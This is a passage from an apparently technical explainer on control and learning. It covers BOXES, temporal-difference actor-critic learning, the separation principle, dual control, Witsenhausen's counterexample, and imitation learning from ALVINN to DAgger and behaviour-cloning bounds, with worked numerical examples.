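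To give credit to individual decisions, BOXES measured how long the pole stayed up after each one. Suppose the program enters a box at step 300 and pushes left, and the pole falls at step 500. The program records a life of 200 steps for "left" in that box. Bad pushes tend to collect short lives because they often lead to a quick fall. UNSW's *BOXES Learning to Control a Pole and Cart* describes a version in which the program compares the values of the two pushes in a box and chooses the push with the higher value, or chooses at random if they are equal.

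This is fairer than the boat race, because a decision made long before the fall receives less blame than one made just before it. But a decision's recorded life still depends on everything the program did afterwards, so a good push may look bad because a poor one followed. The program also learns only when the pole falls, and falls become rarer as it improves. The time axis of a learning curve for BOXES in Michie (1982) extends to 70 hours.

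### A prediction in place of a teacher

The first really satisfactory solution was a machine that learned to predict failure as well as to act. In *Neuronlike adaptive elements that can solve difficult learning control problems*, Barto, Sutton and Anderson (1983) trained two simple elements to balance a simulated pole. One chose the pushes, and the other predicted how close the system was to failure. Researchers now call them the actor and the critic. Widrow had already used "critic" in the title of a 1973 paper to mean a source of feedback that judges performance without giving the correct answer.

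The critic works because predictions are easier to train than actions. Someone who predicts tomorrow's temperature can learn the correct answer by waiting a day. Similarly, Widrow and Winter's predictor for electrical signals receives a delayed copy of the signal and uses the current value as the label, so nobody has to know how the signal works to train it.

Balancing a pole is harder than this because the fall may come thousands of steps later. The critic therefore doesn't wait for it. It compares its prediction with the one it makes a moment later, when it has slightly better information. Let V(x) be its prediction for situation x, where 0 means no expected trouble and −1 means an immediate fall. The system receives a reward r of −1 when the pole falls and 0 otherwise. After each push takes it from situation x to situation x′, it calculates

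δ = r + γV(x′) − V(x)

and changes the prediction by

change in V(x) = β · δ

Here γ is a number slightly below 1 that gives less weight to distant failures, and β sets the speed of learning. After a fall there is no next situation, so V(x′) counts as zero. The method is called temporal-difference learning because δ depends on the difference between predictions made at successive times. The update is close to Adaline's error correction, but r + γV(x′) replaces the label a teacher would supply.

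A small example shows how the prediction of a fall spreads back to earlier situations. The pole can only be upright, tilted or steep, with γ = 0.9 and β = 0.5, and all predictions start at zero. In each of the first three runs, the pole goes from upright to tilted to steep and then falls.

| | V(upright) | V(tilted) | V(steep) |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| After run 1 | 0 | 0 | −0.50 |
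| After run 2 | 0 | −0.23 | −0.75 |
| After run 3 | −0.10 | −0.45 | −0.88 |

In run 1, the prediction error δ is zero until the last step, where it is −1, and V(steep) falls by half of that, to −0.50. In run 2, the move from tilted to steep gives δ = 0.9 × (−0.50) − 0 = −0.45, so V(tilted) falls to about −0.23 before the fall itself. By run 3, V(upright) has also become negative.

Now suppose the fourth run starts with the pole tilted, and the actor happens to push the other way. The pole returns to upright, and

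δ = 0 + 0.9 × (−0.10) − (−0.45) = +0.36

The push earned no reward, so r is zero. But the prospects have improved, so the actor can use the positive δ in place of a reward and make that push more likely when the pole is tilted. A negative δ would have made the push less likely. The actor adds random noise to its choices so that it sometimes tries both pushes. The system also keeps a fading record of recent pushes, so each δ adjusts the likelihood of several of them, with the largest changes to the latest ones.

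The actor therefore gets feedback at every step, even in a run without a fall. In simulations by Barto and colleagues, their system learned to balance the pole for much longer than a version of BOXES given the same number of attempts. The comparison was fairly direct because they had kept the division of the state into boxes. This also meant that their system, like BOXES, depended on the designers' choice of ranges. With a box as badly chosen as the category "leaning right", the actor would have failed however much feedback it received.

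A learned critic is also less dependable than a teacher. Its predictions are uninformed at first and can mislead the actor until they improve. Unlike a recogniser's labels, the values it must predict also change during training, because a lean that once led to a fall becomes harmless when the actor learns to correct it.

Sutton, who developed the temporal-difference method further in 1988, compared it with waiting for the outcome. He gave the example of a forecaster who predicts each day whether it will rain on Saturday. The conventional method stores the week's predictions and corrects them all on Saturday, while the temporal-difference method can correct Monday's prediction on Tuesday. Sutton argued that the temporal-difference method needs less memory, spreads out the calculation, and learns more from the same experience. He identified the earliest well-known use as Samuel's checkers program,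 which adjusted its evaluation of a position to agree better with its evaluation of the next one. The idea also served as a model of how animals learn by conditioning, as Barto (1990) discusses.

Control engineers already had a method, dynamic programming, for judging actions by their later consequences. It works backwards from outcomes to find the best action in each situation. According to Barto, Sutton and Watkins, it can solve problems with delayed consequences if there is an accurate model of the system. They place the 1983 critic in the same framework. The critic makes a similar backward calculation gradually, from experience, so it doesn't need the model.

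### Recognition had a credit problem too

Recognition was not always easy to train. A single Adaline could learn only a small fraction of possible distinctions, so researchers wanted to connect many of them in layers. A teacher can label the final output of such a network but has no labels for the elements inside it, so someone has to work out which elements were responsible for a mistake. Widrow and Lehr recall that the Stanford group failed to find a rule for training several layers and turned to signal processing instead.

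In 1983, Barto and colleagues argued that an element inside a learning network faces a problem at least as hard as that of a controller balancing a pole, because it too receives only distant feedback about the effect of its output.

Backpropagation solved this problem for recognition by calculating how a small change to any weight would change the final error. Paul Werbos developed it in the early 1970s, and Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams made it widely known in the 1980s. It works because the designer knows every step of the arithmetic between a weight and the output. A controller's push affects the pole through a physical system whose equations the learner may not know, so it may be unable to calculate how changing a weight would change the error. This explains the difficulty of training controllers better than the delay alone does.

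### Rules called classifiers

John Holland of the University of Michigan attacked the same problem with if-then rules. His learning classifier systems, which he developed from the 1970s, have caused some confusion because Holland called each rule a classifier although it selects an action. Suppose four bits record whether the pole leans right, whether it is moving right, whether the cart is right of centre, and whether the cart is moving right. One rule might be

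11## → push right

where # means "either value". The condition does classify, since it separates the situations that match from those that don't. But the set of rules as a whole is a policy, and a system that uses it to push a cart is a controller.

Holland distributed credit through a kind of market. Each rule has a strength, and the rules that match the current situation bid a fixed fraction of theirs for the right to act. The winner pays its bid to the rule that acted just before it, and collects any reward that its own action brings. This payment scheme is the bucket brigade. If a rule has strength S, the next rule to act has strength S′, and each pays a fraction c, then

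change in S = r + cS′ − cS

With c = 0.1, a rule of strength 100 passes 10 to the rule that acted before it. If a rule of strength 200 acts next, the first rule receives 20 and its strength rises to 110. When r is zero, a rule's strength changes by c(S′ − S), which is the temporal-difference update with no discount for delay. Sutton accordingly listed the bucket brigade among the methods similar to Samuel's.

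Holland's systems could also change their own categories, which BOXES and the 1983 pole balancer could not. A genetic algorithm, a search method modelled on natural selection, replaced weak rules with new ones built from parts of strong rules. If a condition grouped situations that needed different actions, its rule would sometimes lead to failure and tend to lose strength. The system could thus favour categories that were useful for acting, the standard Minsky had set for recognition in 1960. But it had to learn the categories and the value of its actions at the same time. In a long chain of rules, reward moved back only one rule per run, so the system could discard a useful early rule before any reward reached it.

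## When can recognition and action be designed separately without loss?

An engineer would usually prefer to build a good recogniser first and then a controller that uses its output, rather than have a machine learn categories and actions together, as Holland did. In some problems, the two can be designed separately without loss, provided the recogniser's output contains everything the controller needs. In others, no recogniser output is sufficient, because the best action depends partly on what information that action will reveal.

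### A single decision

A machine that has to choose one action should choose the one with the lowest expected loss, which is the average of the possible losses weighted by their probabilities:

best action = the a that minimises Σ_y p(y|x) · L(a, y)

Here p(y|x) is the probability of category y given the input x, and L(a, y) is the loss from action a when the true category is y. A gain counts as a negative loss.

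Suppose a stone has a 0.3 probability of being a diamond, a diamond is worth 10 points, and lifting any stone loses 1 point. Picking up the stone gains 0.3 × 10 − 1 = 2 points on average, while leaving it gains nothing, so the machine should pick it up. Yet the most accurate single label for the stone is "not diamond", which is right 70% of the time. A controller that receives only this label and follows the rule "if diamond then pick up" will leave the stone, missing an average gain of 2 points each time.

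The best label minimises the number of errors, and so treats all errors as equally bad. Here, however, leaving a diamond forgoes a gain of 9, while lifting a piece of glass loses only 1, so lifting an object is worthwhile whenever the probability that it is a diamond is above 0.1. An engineer could lower the classifier's cut-off from 0.5 to 0.1 so that the label leads to the right action. But the label would then mean "worth lifting", and the engineer would have to know the gains and losses before designing the classifier. If the cost of lifting rose to 4, the cut-off would have to rise to 0.4. If the classifier outputs the probability instead, only the controller's rule has to change.

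Designing recognition and action separately does not make a single decision worse if the classifier gives the true probability of each category and the loss depends only on the action and the category. The second condition fails if large diamonds are worth more than small ones, because the best action may then differ between two stones that are equally likely to be diamonds.

A real classifier only estimates the probabilities. It is calibrated if its estimates match the actual frequencies, so that, for example, about 30% of the inputs it gives a probability of 0.3 belong to the category. If only 5% of the stones given 0.3 were diamonds, lifting them would lose 0.5 per stone on average. Calibration alone doesn't make a classifier useful, since one that gives every stone the overall proportion of diamonds is calibrated but doesn't distinguish between stones. But calibration does guarantee that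 a controller using the expected-loss rule will do as well as any controller that sees only the classifier's output.

C. K. Chow, who studied character-reading machines in the 1950s, analysed when a machine should withhold a label. If a wrong label incurs a loss of 1 and withholding incurs a loss of d, the machine should give a label only when the most probable category has a probability of at least 1 − d. With d = 0.2, it would withhold a label from the stone above, because 0.7 is less than 0.8. An expert could then examine the stone. One who identified every stone correctly would lift only the diamonds, for an average gain of 0.3 × 9 = 2.7 per stone instead of 2, so the expert's opinion is worth up to 0.7 per stone.

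### Estimating and steering

For a sequence of decisions, engineers can still design recognition and action separately if the system is linear, the objective is quadratic and the noise is Gaussian. In a linear system, effects are proportional to their causes and add together. A quadratic objective is a sum of squares, and Gaussian noise follows a bell curve.

Take a tank of water that a controller has to keep at a target temperature. Let s be the true temperature in degrees above the target, z the thermometer's reading, and u the change that the controller makes, with negative values for cooling. From one minute to the next,

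s_{t+1} = s_t + u_t + w_t

z_t = s_t + v_t

where w is random heating or cooling from outside and v is the thermometer's error. Both have an average of 0 and a variance of 1, and each minute costs s² + u².

The recogniser here is a Kalman filter, a standard method of estimating a changing quantity from noisy readings. It predicts the temperature from its last estimate and the controller's action, and then moves the prediction part of the way towards the new reading:

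new estimate = prediction + g · (reading − prediction)

The fraction g is M/(M + 1), where M is the variance of the prediction's error. Correction reduces the variance of the error to M/(M + 1), and the next minute's random heating adds 1 to it. If the variance starts at 1, M is 2 and g is 2/3. The next values are 5/8 and 13/21, and g soon settles at about 0.618.

The controller multiplies the estimate ŝ by a constant and acts against it:

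u = −k · ŝ

Over a long run the best value of k is also 0.618. The two values are the same because this example weights the two costs equally and gives the two noises equal variances. If the filter predicts 3 degrees and the thermometer reads 5, the new estimate is 3 + 0.618 × 2 = 4.24, so the controller cools the tank by 0.618 × 4.24 = 2.62 degrees.

By the separation principle, no other way of turning readings into actions, however complicated, has a lower average cost. One engineer can therefore work out g from the physics and the noise, and another can work out k from the physics and the costs. A better thermometer changes only g, and more expensive fuel changes only k. Engineers use the term "certainty equivalence" for acting as if the estimate were the truth.

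The guarantee applies only among controllers that have the same thermometer. In this example the average cost is 2.24 per minute. A perfect thermometer would reduce it to 1.62, which no controller can reach with the imperfect one.

### Why the proof works

Georgiou and Lindquist (2011), in *The Separation Principle in Stochastic Control, Redux*, review the usual proof, which rewrites the cost by completing the square. In the tank example, let p be the weight on the next minute's squared temperature that accounts for all later costs. Leaving out the random heating, which adds the same amount whatever the action, the part of the cost that involves u is

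u² + p(s + u)² = (1 + p)(u + ks)² + ks², where k = p/(1 + p)

The last term depends only on the present temperature, which the action can't change, so the controller needs only to make (u + ks)² small. If it knew the temperature, it would choose u = −ks. It has only the estimate, which differs from the truth by an error e = s − ŝ. But

average of (u + ks)² = average of (u + kŝ)² + k² · (average of e²)

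The cross term is zero because u and ŝ depend only on the readings so far, and the error has mean zero given those readings. Choosing u = −kŝ makes the first term on the right zero.

This is the best choice as long as the action does not affect the errors. In the tank it doesn't, because cooling the water by 2.62 degrees lowers both the true temperature and the filter's prediction by 2.62 degrees.

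According to Georgiou and Lindquist, many early proofs for systems that run continuously took for granted that the controller's actions don't change what the readings reveal. This has to be proved if the controller reacts instantly and in a nonlinear way. The problem doesn't arise in the usual case, where the system runs in discrete steps, or if the controller takes even a short time to process each reading. Georgiou and Lindquist also extend the separation principle to some kinds of non-Gaussian noise. The best estimate is then still an average over the possible states, but a Kalman filter may no longer produce it.

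The quadratic penalty matters because it makes uncertainty add the same amount to the expected penalty whichever action the controller takes. Suppose instead that the tank cracks at 10 degrees above the target. If the estimated temperature is 8 degrees above the target, the controller should cool more strongly when that estimate might be wrong by 3 degrees than when it is nearly exact, so it needs the uncertainty as well as the estimate.

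*Sensor Management in Multi-Stage Stochastic Control Problems with Imperfect State Information* (2025) describes a more general separation, in which the estimator passes the probability of every possible state to the controller. This works for many nonlinear systems, but the number of possible states can be enormous. The separation also applies only while the system is running, because whoever designs the controller still has to consider how each action will affect later probabilities.

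### Actions that gather information

The proof fails if actions affect the size of the estimation errors. Suppose the thermometer becomes less accurate away from the target, so that the variance of its error is 1 + s² instead of 1. *State-Dependent Observation Noise Reintroduces Epistemic Value in Linear-Gaussian Active Inference* (Corva, 2026) works through this case with the same equations as the tank. The controller starts with an estimate of 0 and a variance of 1. If it leaves the temperature alone, g is 2/3 and the next reading reduces the variance to 0.67. If it raises the temperature by 2 degrees, g is only 2/7 and the variance after the reading is 1.43. Corva simplifies by calculating the noise at the predicted temperature, but the direction of the effect is clear. Here the most informative temperature is also the target. If the thermometer worked best at 2 degrees above the target,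 the controller would have to trade off reaching the target against measuring the temperature well.

The Soviet engineer A. A. Feldbaum analysed such conflicts in 1960 under the name "dual control". Annaswamy and Fradkov explain that his ideal controller combines caution with probing, which means taking actions to test how the system responds.

Caution is easiest to see when the controller doesn't know how strongly its actions work. Suppose an action u changes the temperature by bu, where b has an average of 1 and a variance of 1. If the tank is 4 degrees too hot and only the next minute's squared temperature counts, the expected cost is

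average of (4 + bu)² = (4 + u)² + u²

Certainty equivalence treats b as exactly 1 and chooses u = −4, which gives an expected cost of 16, the same as doing nothing. The best choice is u = −2, which halves the expected cost to 8. *Dual Control for Approximate Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* (2015) calls this kind of rule "cautious" control because it reduces the action when uncertainty is high.

But a controller can be so cautious that it never learns. If the labels have come off the hot and cold taps, b is equally likely to be +1 or −1, and the expected squared error for the next minute is 16 + u². A cautious controller minimises this by leaving the taps alone. After two minutes its total squared error is 32, and it still doesn't know which tap is which. If it instead turns one tap by one unit, the temperature ends up 5 or 3 from its target, for an average squared error of 17. Without noise,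 that identifies the tap, and the controller can reach the target in the second minute, so the total stays at 17. A bank probes in the same way when it approves a few random applicants below its credit cut-off.

In 1974, Yaakov Bar-Shalom and Edison Tse gave a condition under which probing is unnecessary. They argued that, with linear dynamics and quadratic costs, certainty equivalence is optimal if and only if actions don't affect the uncertainty of the estimates. Derpich and Yüksel later found an error in the "only if" part and gave a counterexample. In *Dual Effect and Certainty Equivalence Revisited for a Linear-Gaussian Dual Control Problem*, Wang, Ju and Hjalmarsson (2026) show how an action can produce information that has no value for control.

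In their model, the controller tries to match its input u to an unknown number θ, and observes θu plus noise with a variance of 1. If its estimate of θ is m with variance P, the variance after the observation is

P / (1 + Pu²)

An input of 0 therefore teaches it nothing, while an input of 3 reduces a variance of 1 to 0.1. Write η for the reduction. The observation also shifts the estimate, by a random amount whose variance is exactly η. If later costs have the form m² + λP, their expected value is

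m² + η + λ(P − η)

With λ = 1 the two η terms cancel. The controller can then choose u = m without considering the value of information, even though its choice affects how much it learns. With λ = 2, m = 1 and P = 1, the best input is about 1.2 instead of 1. Wang and colleagues chose these later costs as illustrations and didn't derive them from a complete control problem.

Dynamic programming can in principle find the best mixture of probing and caution, but the calculation is usually too large. Certainty equivalence can be used instead, and the loss per step from using it can shrink with time. *Optimistic robust linear quadratic dual control* (2019) cites a proof that a controller can do nearly as well as possible by repeatedly re-estimating an unknown linear system and treating the latest estimate as true. The controller's total loss relative to one that knew the system from the start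 grows roughly with the square root of the number of steps, so the average loss per step is about ten times smaller over 10,000 steps than over 100. The proof requires the initial uncertainty to be small enough that the controller keeps the system stable, so it doesn't cover the unlabelled taps.

*Minimax optimal dual control* (Rantzer, 2026) gives an exact solution for a special case with a single input. The controller adds random variation to its actions until it has enough data, then relies on certainty equivalence.

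### Witsenhausen's two controllers

Separation can also fail in a linear system with quadratic penalties, Gaussian noise and a sensor of constant accuracy. In 1968 Hans Witsenhausen constructed an example with two controllers that can't communicate. The first sees the exact starting state s₀ and moves it to s₁ = s₀ + u₁, with a penalty proportional to u₁². The second receives a noisy reading of s₁ and chooses u₂ to cancel s₁. Its action carries no penalty, but the remaining error adds a penalty of (s₁ − u₂)².

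Suppose s₀ has a standard deviation of 5, the noise has a standard deviation of 1, and the first move carries a penalty of 0.04u₁². If the first controller does nothing, the second must rely on its noisy reading, and the expected penalty is about 0.96. If the first controller cancels the whole state, the expected penalty is 0.04 × 25 = 1. The best rule that makes each action proportional to its controller's observation still has an expected penalty of about 0.96.

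A nonlinear rule does much better. The first controller moves every positive state to +5 and every negative state to −5, so a starting state of 3 becomes 5 and −8 becomes −5. The average cost of these moves is about 0.40. The moves also work partly as a message to the second controller, which can distinguish +5 from −5 almost without error. The total cost is therefore about 0.40, less than half that of the best proportional rule.

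Corva points out that this problem differs from dual control because its difficulty comes from two controllers having different information. The separation principle assumes a single controller that remembers all its readings and actions. *Numerical Evaluation of Exact Person-by-Person Optimal Nonlinear Control Strategies* (2020) notes that simple linear rules are optimal for some values of the costs and noise. *The finite-dimensional Witsenhausen counterexample* (2010) reports that nonlinear rules can beat linear ones by an arbitrarily large factor for other values. Nobody has found the optimal rule for the general problem.

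A perfect, instantaneous connection between the two controllers would remove the difficulty. But Grover and Sahai (2010), in *Is Witsenhausen's counterexample a relevant toy?*, argue that the difficulty remains if the connection is imperfect. They also show that nonlinear rules keep their large advantage when the noise is bounded, so the result doesn't depend on the rare extreme values that Gaussian noise allows.

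### Training the parts together or apart

These theorems assume that the designer can calculate the best estimator and the best controller. Designers who train neural networks have no guarantee of finding either, so they need experiments to measure how much performance they lose by training the two separately. Moczulski, Xu and colleagues (2015) tested this in *A Controller-Recognizer Framework*, on a task in which a controller acts to help a recogniser. Taylor, Berrueta and Murphey (2021), in *Active Learning in Robotics*, use the roboticist Ruzena Bajcsy's remark "We do not just see, we look" to describe the difference between passive and active sensing.

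Each picture was 60 pixels square and contained a handwritten digit among fragments of other digits. The controller could shift the picture up, down, left or right. After a fixed number of steps, the recogniser classified the digit using the central 28-by-28-pixel square.

In joint training, both networks learned from the recogniser's success. The controller needed reinforcement learning, because backpropagation couldn't pass through the program that shifted the pictures. In separate training, the controller first learned to centre the digit without being told which digit it was. Moczulski and colleagues then held the controller fixed and trained the recogniser on the pictures it produced. In another version, they went on to adjust the controller to improve recognition.

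| What the controller saw | Error, trained together | Error, trained apart | Error, trained apart and then adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|
| The whole picture | 3.82% | 4.79% | 3.57% |
| The whole picture at low resolution | 3.42% | 4.89% | 3.53% |
| Only the centre | 4.28% | 5.42% | 4.51% |

Separate training increased the number of errors by between 25% and 43%, and the later adjustment removed most or all of the increase. The best earlier result from a single network that did both jobs was 4.04%. If the tests used the usual 10,000 digits, each figure has a standard error of about 0.2 percentage points. In that case, the increase from separate training is too large to be due to chance, but the differences between the first and last columns of results could be.

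Separate training also made the controller reusable. After learning to centre the digits 0, 1, 2, 3 and 9, it worked with a new recogniser for the digits 4 to 8, which had an error of 2.68%. That figure isn't comparable with the others, since choosing among five digits is easier than choosing among ten. Still, the controller evidently didn't need to recognise a digit to centre it. The task was also forgiving, because the recogniser gave its answer only after the controller had finished, so a wrong label could never affect a later picture.

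## What goes wrong when a classifier trained on examples is made to act?

When a classifier steers a vehicle, every wrong answer changes the pictures it receives next. Dean Pomerleau of Carnegie Mellon University encountered this problem in the late 1980s with ALVINN (Autonomous Land Vehicle In a Neural Network), which drove a converted Chevy van. ALVINN started out as a classifier that took in a picture of the road and selected one of a row of steering directions. Pomerleau found that a good driver provides poor training data for such a machine.

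### A van trained on its driver

Pomerleau's *ALVINN* (1989) describes the first version of a neural network that steered a van. The network had 45 output units, one for each direction from sharp left to sharp right, and the van steered in the direction of the most active unit. Pomerleau trained the network on 1,200 computer-generated pictures of roads, each labelled with the curve that would bring the van to the centre of the road seven metres ahead. On new artificial pictures, its output was within two units of the correct one about 90% of the time. The network also drove the real van along a 400-metre path through a wood at half a metre per second.

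Artificial road images took hours to generate, and a network trained on gentle bends failed on sharp ones. In *Efficient Training of Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation*, Pomerleau used imitation learning instead. Each camera picture taken while a person drove the van became a training example, labelled with the person's steering direction.

Because the person kept to the middle of the road, these recordings contained no pictures taken from near the edge and no labels showing how to steer back from there. Recordings of an operator who never lets the pole lean far similarly lack examples of recovery. Asking the person to drive badly wouldn't solve this, because the recordings would then also include examples of steering off the road. Training on hundreds of similar pictures from a long straight stretch, all with the same label, could also make the network lose what it had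 learned about bends and steer straight ahead everywhere.

Pomerleau made the missing pictures from the ones he had. Software shifted each picture seven times to the left and seven times to the right, in steps of 25 centimetres, so that the van appeared to be up to 1.75 metres out of position. It moved the nearby road more than the distant road to keep the perspective right. It also used geometry to correct the steering label for each displacement, so only one label in each set of 15 came directly from the driver's behaviour.

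ALVINN's network trained on a changing collection of 200 pictures. Each new set of 15 replaced the ten pictures that the network handled best and five chosen at random, which kept pictures of straight road from filling the collection. After about five minutes of training at 4 miles per hour, ALVINN could drive on the same road, including parts it had not trained on, at the van's top speed of 20 miles per hour.

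Pomerleau also changed the labels themselves. In ordinary classification the target is 1 for the correct unit and 0 for all the others, so an answer one unit away counts as just as wrong as one at the far end of the row. But a van that steers one unit too far left is in much less trouble than one that turns sharply off the road. By this time ALVINN had 30 output units, and Pomerleau trained them towards a hill of values centred on the correct direction:

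target for unit i = e^(−dᵢ²/10)

where dᵢ is the unit's distance from the correct direction. If that direction lies halfway between two units, their targets are both 0.98, and the targets further out are 0.80, 0.54, 0.29 and so on. Two nearly identical pictures then need nearly identical outputs, which makes the task easier to learn. The van now steered by the centre of the hill in the network's output instead of by the most active unit, so it could take a direction between two units.

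The shifted pictures covered only one kind of gap in the driver's examples. A four-minute training run might include hardly any passing cars, and the network could drive erratically when one appeared. Pomerleau added artificial examples of such rare scenes, as he reports in *Progress in Neural Network-based Vision for Autonomous Robot Driving* (1992). A network trained on two miles of highway then drove 21.2 miles at speeds of up to 55 miles per hour. This works as long as the designer can foresee what the examples will lack.

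### How small errors add up

ALVINN's difficulty is an example of compounding error, in which mistakes build up because one wrong action leads to situations where further mistakes are more likely.

Suppose that, in situations like those in its training data, a policy makes a mistake with probability 0.001 at each step and loses 1 point for each mistake. If a tester shows it 100 independent pictures, the expected number of mistakes is 100 × 0.001 = 0.1.

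Now let the policy drive for 100 steps, and suppose that its first mistake takes it somewhere unfamiliar, where it goes wrong at every remaining step. A first mistake at step 1 then costs 100 points, one at step 2 costs 99, and one at the last step costs 1. The first mistake is about equally likely to come at any step, so

expected cost ≈ 0.001 × (100 + 99 + … + 1) = 0.001 × 5,050 ≈ 5

The error rate is the same as before, but the total error is fifty times higher. Doubling the drive to 200 steps roughly quadruples the total error, whereas doubling the number of independent pictures would only double the mistakes.

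Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, proved a general limit on the damage. If each of T steps costs between 0 and 1, and ε is the policy's average error in the situations the expert visits, then

cost of the policy ≤ cost of the expert + T²ε

For the example above, the limit is 100² × 0.001 = 10 points, twice the calculated loss. The limit is higher because the average error can be 0.001 even if all the errors occur at the first step. A policy that errs with probability 0.1 at the first step and never afterwards has that average, but it loses all 100 points in one drive out of ten.

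The quadratic limit describes the worst case. A policy that steers half a degree wrong on one image can usually correct itself on the next if its training covered the slightly shifted view. Whether errors compound in practice therefore depends on how easily the policy can recover.

### DAgger

Pomerleau had to guess which unfamiliar situations his network would reach. A year after the quadratic bound, its creators and Geoffrey Gordon published a method that finds them by letting the policy act. It is called DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, give these steps:

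1. An expert performs the task, and the computer trains a first policy on the recorded situations and actions.
2. The policy takes control, and the computer records the situations it gets into.
3. The expert supplies the correct action for each of those situations.
4. The computer adds the new examples to all the earlier ones and trains a new policy on the whole collection.
5. The computer repeats steps 2 to 4 for a set number of rounds, and the designer keeps the policy that performs best in validation.

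The expert can also make some of the decisions in step 2 during the early rounds, because a poor policy spends much of its time in situations that a better one would never reach.

In DAgger, the policy's own actions determine which situations it sees, as they do for any controller. But each situation comes with an immediate correct answer, like a classifier's training examples, so there is no need to work out which of a hundred actions caused a failure.

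Under certain conditions, the extra cost then grows in proportion to T instead of T²:

cost of the policy ≤ cost of the expert + uTε + a term that shrinks with more rounds

Here u is the most that a single wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. If the expert can always repair a mistake with only 2 points added, u is 2 and the main term for the 100-step drive is 2 × 100 × 0.001 = 0.2. If one wrong action sends the van over a cliff, the expert's advice comes too late to help, so u is 100 and the main term is 10 again.

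The ε in this formula also has a different meaning, which is the lowest average error that any single policy of the chosen type could achieve over all the situations collected, including the recoveries. If the type is too simple to fit both normal driving and recovery, ε stays large however many rounds the designer runs. The proof also requires a training method whose average performance over the rounds approaches that of the best single policy.

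Ross and colleagues tested DAgger on two video games. In one, Super Tux Kart, a linear rule steered a kart around a track floating in space, using a shrunken image of the screen. Training the rule on more laps by a human player did not reduce the number of falls, because the laps were nearly all alike. With DAgger, which added one lap per round of training, the kart had stopped falling off by the fifteenth round.

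In Super Mario Bros., the policy that only copied the expert often got stuck against obstacles. The expert always jumped well before reaching them, so the examples never showed what to do right next to one. DAgger's early policies got stuck there too, which put that situation into the training data, and the later policies learned to get free. They covered about 3,000 of a possible 4,200 to 4,300 units of distance per stage.

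Ross and colleagues also applied DAgger to reading handwritten words one letter at a time. A classifier that judged each letter separately got 82% right. Adding the previous letter as an input raised this to 83.6%, but that letter was always correct in training, while in use it was the classifier's own last answer. Using DAgger to train the classifier on its own answers, including its mistakes, raised accuracy to 85.5%. The gain was small because a misread letter does not change the image of the next one. A program that writes text one word at a time is more vulnerable to its own mistakes, since everything it reads back may be its own output.

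The main drawback of DAgger is that it needs an expert to label new situations in every round. Mario's expert was a planning program with access to the game's internal state, so it could label 5,000 situations per round. Labeling is harder for a human expert, who has to judge the right steering angle for a vehicle they aren't steering. Step 2 also requires a half-trained policy to make real mistakes, which is dangerous on a road but not in a game. *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics* (2026) nevertheless calls the method standard. The robots in that paper learned with HG-DAgger, a variant in which a person decides when to take over.

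### When the length of the task doesn't matter

For more than a decade, researchers took the T² bound as a reason to prefer methods like DAgger to plain copying. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) showed that under some conditions copying from recordings does not have this disadvantage.

They argue that the loss depends on how mistakes are distributed across runs. A policy with an average error of 0.001 over 100-step runs might get everything wrong in one run out of a thousand and be perfect in the rest. It would then lose at most 0.001 × 100 = 0.1 points per run on average. If it instead made a single mistake in one run out of ten, it could lose up to 0.1 × 100 = 10 points per run on average. The average error is the same in both cases, so it is the wrong thing to measure. The chance that a run contains any mistake is a better guide to the loss.

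The chance that the policy and the expert disagree somewhere in a run can be estimated from recordings of the expert alone. Until their first disagreement, they take the same actions and meet the same situations, so this chance is the same whichever of them is in control.

Training can keep it low by using the logarithmic loss, which penalises a policy by log(1/p) when it gives probability p to the expert's action. A policy that gives the action a probability of 0.999 receives a penalty of 0.001, and one that gives it 0.01 receives 4.6. Added up over a run, these penalties equal the logarithm of 1 divided by the probability of the entire sequence of actions, so the training fits whole runs instead of isolated steps. Foster and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

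shortfall in return ≤ 8R · log(2N/δ) / n

where R is the largest possible return, N is the number of candidate policies and n is the number of recorded runs. The length of the task does not appear. With 1,000 candidates, 1,000 recordings and a return of 1 for success and 0 for failure, the policy will succeed at most about 8.5 percentage points less often than the expert, with 95% confidence. This holds whether the task takes 100 steps or 10,000.

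The guarantee holds only if the expert always takes the same action in the same situation, the candidates include the expert's own policy, and the policy uses the same adjustable numbers at every step. Using a separate rule for each step instead would make N grow enormously with the length of the task. If every step can earn a point, R also grows with length, and the shortfall grows in proportion to T rather than T².

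Under these conditions, Foster and colleagues show that no method can do better in general, even one that can consult an expert. DAgger's success in the kart game is compatible with this result, because the candidate policies there almost certainly did not include the expert's. A linear rule applied to a few hundred pixels can hardly reproduce a human player exactly. Foster and colleagues caution that such a mismatch may give interactive methods an advantage in practice.

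### When actions are continuous

A year later, Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) reached a seemingly opposite conclusion in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*. They proved that on some tasks, the error from copying an expert grows exponentially with the length of the task, even when the expert is smooth and predictable and the machine naturally settles down after a disturbance. In their main theorem, the error grows at least as fast as 1.05 to the power T, where T is the number of steps, up to a ceiling. At that rate, an error of one millimetre becomes 13 centimetres after 100 steps and 17 metres after 200.

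The two results concern different kinds of action. A Go player either chooses the expert's move or doesn't, and with enough examples a policy may match the expert throughout a game. A steering angle can take any value in a range. If the expert steers 3 degrees, a good policy may steer 3.01, but it will almost never steer exactly 3. Almost every run therefore contains a disagreement, which makes the guarantee of Foster and colleagues useless, because it depends on the chance of any disagreement. For continuous actions, the outcome depends on whether the small differences shrink or grow.

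Errors can grow because the learner doesn't know how the machine responds to its actions. Suppose a car's distance from the centre line shrinks to 0.6 of its value at each step if nobody touches the wheel. On a normal car, a correction of 0.6 times the distance brings the car back to the centre in one step. On a car with reversed steering, the same correction makes the distance grow by 20% at every step. Each car can be kept steady, but the way of steering that works on one is unsafe on the other.

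In the tasks that Simchowitz and colleagues constructed, the recordings don't show which of two machines the learner has. Doing nothing would be safe on both but wouldn't match the expert's recorded actions. Any smooth policy that does match them makes one of the machines unstable. This resembles the problem of the unlabelled taps, except that a learner with only recordings can't experiment to find out which machine it has.

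Simchowitz and colleagues also identify ways to avoid exponential growth in error. Their main theorem covers only policies that respond smoothly to the current situation, with either no randomness or the same amount everywhere. Copying also works if the expert's recordings are sufficiently spread out around the usual path, which Pomerleau tried to achieve artificially with shifted pictures. But if the machine can be unstable and the recordings are narrow, no method of learning from recordings alone can rule out exponential growth.

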